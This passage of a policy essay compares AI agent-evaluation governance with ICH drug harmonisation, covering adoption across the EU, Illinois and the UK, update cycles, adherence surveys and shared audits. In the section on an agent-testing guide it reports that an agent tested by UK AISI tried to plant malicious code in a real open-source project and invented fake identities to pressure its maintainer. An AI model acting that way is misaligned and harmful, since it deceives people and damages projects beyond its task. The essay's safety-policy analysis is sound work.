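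| Illinois's law | No | A developer's promise | A private auditor from 2028, and the attorney general |
| Government purchasing | No | A term in a contract | The buyer or a certified evaluator |
| Frameworks outside these laws | Not usually | A developer's choice | Nobody outside the company |

### A guide to testing agents, followed to three places

Suppose that in January 2027 the AI Network's members start writing a guide to evaluating AI agents. They have useful material, including their third joint test, the American draft and a protocol from METR. They can also learn from a failure in July 2026, when an agent that UK AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it.

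The draft might require evaluators to:

- state which tools the agent had, how many attempts it made and how much computing it used;
- confirm that each task is solvable before they score it;
- read a sample of the failed runs;
- cut off the internet unless the test needs it, and otherwise watch the agent as it works.

In ICH, industry associations would have to accept this document at Step 2a. The institutes would instead publish it themselves, consult for two months and revise it. Their first guide took less than eight months without a public consultation, so a year is a reasonable guess for this one.

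The guide could stop at Step 4. ICH's regulators can vote if they fail to agree, but the AI Network has no published voting rule. The American institute might object or not take part. The other members could still publish the guide with a list of those that support it. That would be better than waiting, though American developers might take the guide less seriously.

In the EU, the AI Office could announce that it will normally treat an agent evaluation as reproducible if the developer followed the guide. A developer that used another method would have to show that it was as good. Signatories to the Code are already supposed to keep a justification for any best practice they rely on, so they would have some of the paperwork ready. The guide would have the most effect in the EU, but even there it would not settle the most important judgment, which is whether a developer should release an agent.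 Two evaluators could follow the guide exactly, agree that an agent completes 30% of a set of cyberattacks, and still disagree about releasing it.

No Illinois official belongs to the AI Network, so the guide would take effect there only if a developer included it in its framework. If a company promised to follow the guide, an auditor in 2028 could ask for records of its agent tests. If the company had run 40 tests with internet access and nobody had watched 12 of them, the auditor could report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The auditor would have little to report if the company had promised only to "consider international best practices".

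UK AISI could apply the guide to its own tests the next day and add it to Inspect, but adoption would stop there. A developer could legally ignore the guide, and the institute would still need that developer's permission to test its next unreleased model. The institute lost such permission for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened.

ICH's adoption mechanism would therefore work in the EU for methods, in Illinois for companies that volunteer, and in Britain only for the institute itself and perhaps for government suppliers.

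### Keeping up with new models

ICH's full procedure is too slow for AI testing because a major guideline takes four to five and a half years. In July 2025, the experts who led the Code's drafting named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models. By November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) was comparing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. If a developer released a new model every four months, it would release 12 to 16 models in the time ICH takes to write one guideline.

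That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new model does not make every testing method obsolete. Evaluators should still keep their final questions separate and report uncertainty, but specific numbers and tasks become outdated much faster. A limit on an agent's computing time that seemed generous for one model may stop the next before it finishes, so its score would understate what it can do.

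The members could keep the principles short and put the details in technical annexes, as ICH did with its latest good clinical practice guideline. The annex for agents could contain the recommended number of attempts, computing limits and examples of suitable tasks. A small standing group could change one entry without reopening the rest, as ICH does for its limits on leftover solvents. This maintenance procedure is probably the most useful part of ICH's drafting rules for the institutes to copy.

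Fixed review dates would help too. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended reviewing it every two years or so, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Two years is reasonable for principles but too long for the annex. The members could review the annex every six months and should give each number in it an expiry date. An outdated minimum can be worse than none, because a company can cite it to defend a weak test.

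Frequent changes to a testing method make it harder for evaluators to compare this year's score with last year's, and for auditors to know which version a company promised to follow. Version numbers would solve the auditors' problem. To help evaluators compare scores, the institutes could test one model under both the old and new versions and publish the difference. New York and Illinois require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so the members could publish larger changes on a yearly schedule that gives companies time to include them.

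### Whether developers want one set of tests

Drug companies supported ICH because several authorities already required tests by law, and their requirements differed. AI developers do not yet face many such requirements. The EU's Code asks for outside evaluations and suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most of them. If three governments each required a separate evaluation of that length, one after another, testing would take 12 weeks instead of four. Developers releasing a new model every four months would quickly start to ask for a shared test. But American and British testing before release is voluntary, so a developer that finds it a burden can cut it short.

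Developers want fewer sets of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's law, and a statement quoted by Global Relay calls a single national standard set by federal law the best approach. But a call for one American law, which might well be weaker than the EU's, is not evidence that developers want ten institutes to agree on how to test agents. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, makes the more relevant argument that standard evaluations would cut companies' costs across borders even if some countries kept the evaluations voluntary. The argument is sensible, but the savings will be small until more governments require tests.

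Most of what the AI Network has written so far concerns coordination. An institute loses nothing by recording its settings the same way as the others, and it can then use their results. Countries are tempted to be lax once a test can delay a release, because a country that accepts a quick test or a higher level of risk may get new models and investment sooner.

Companies already plan for this kind of competition. In July 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses cover cases where a developer might proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, one developer's careless release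 could loosen the limits on all the others.

Elicitation falls between the two kinds of problem, because an evaluator who puts less effort into drawing out a model's capabilities will report a less alarming score. The members should be able to agree on how to report that effort. They will find it harder to agree on a minimum, and harder still on what score should stop a release. Voluntary guidance works well for standardizing reports but poorly for stopping releases, which needs governments that can penalize a developer or close their markets to it.

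### A survey of who follows the guide

An adoption survey would be worth doing, and the AI Network could do it more cheaply than ICH. Ten institutes could fill in a public table within weeks, saying whether they use the guide in their own tests and what they change. That would show formal adoption. To measure adherence, researchers could take a sample of published evaluations and check them for practices that leave a trace:

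- a range of uncertainty around the score;
- separate questions for adjusting the test and for the final result;
- a comparison of automated grades with human ones;
- the model's version and settings.

ICH cannot easily check whether companies follow its guidance by reading applications for new medicines, because those are confidential. AI safety institutes could check the many results that developers and evaluators publish, but they would miss unpublished tests and any practice a company follows without mentioning it.

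Similar comparisons already exist. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's requirements on elicitation, and did the same for outside testing in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford's AI governance institute, searched company documents for statements that matched a draft of the Code. It found them from at least five companies for most of the safety measures, but warned that a match was not a sign of legal compliance. A company's written commitment is evidence of what it intends to do, so a survey should also ask outside evaluators what happened when they tested its models.

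The members should wait until about mid-2027, a year after the guide came out, to run the survey, and then repeat it every year. ICH's gaps of two and three years between surveys would be too long. The results would be most useful for finding advice that nobody follows, which the members could explain better or drop.

### A shared audit for AI evaluators

It is too early for a shared audit like the one for device makers. Device regulators had an international standard for quality systems, a common grading scale and officials who had inspected factories. AI auditors have no equivalent standard. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not specify how to check an evaluation of an AI agent. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build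 the expertise the law will require.

Auditors would also have few customers. If three auditors shared 15 AI developers equally, an auditor that lost one developer would lose a fifth of its clients. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by fees from developers that opted in. Assigning auditors would address the conflict of interest better than the device program does, since device makers choose their own. The weak point is that developers could stay out, and few device makers joined their program while it was voluntary.

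A smaller version could start once Illinois has its first audit reports. Both Illinois and the EU require the developers they cover to manage serious risks and keep records. An auditor could check the common requirements once and then add the questions specific to each place, as device auditors do. The AI Office could use the report as evidence while keeping its own power to investigate. Until the first reports arrive, the institutes could watch each other's evaluators during joint tests and agree on what a competent evaluator does, which they will need to do before they can recognize anyone's audit.
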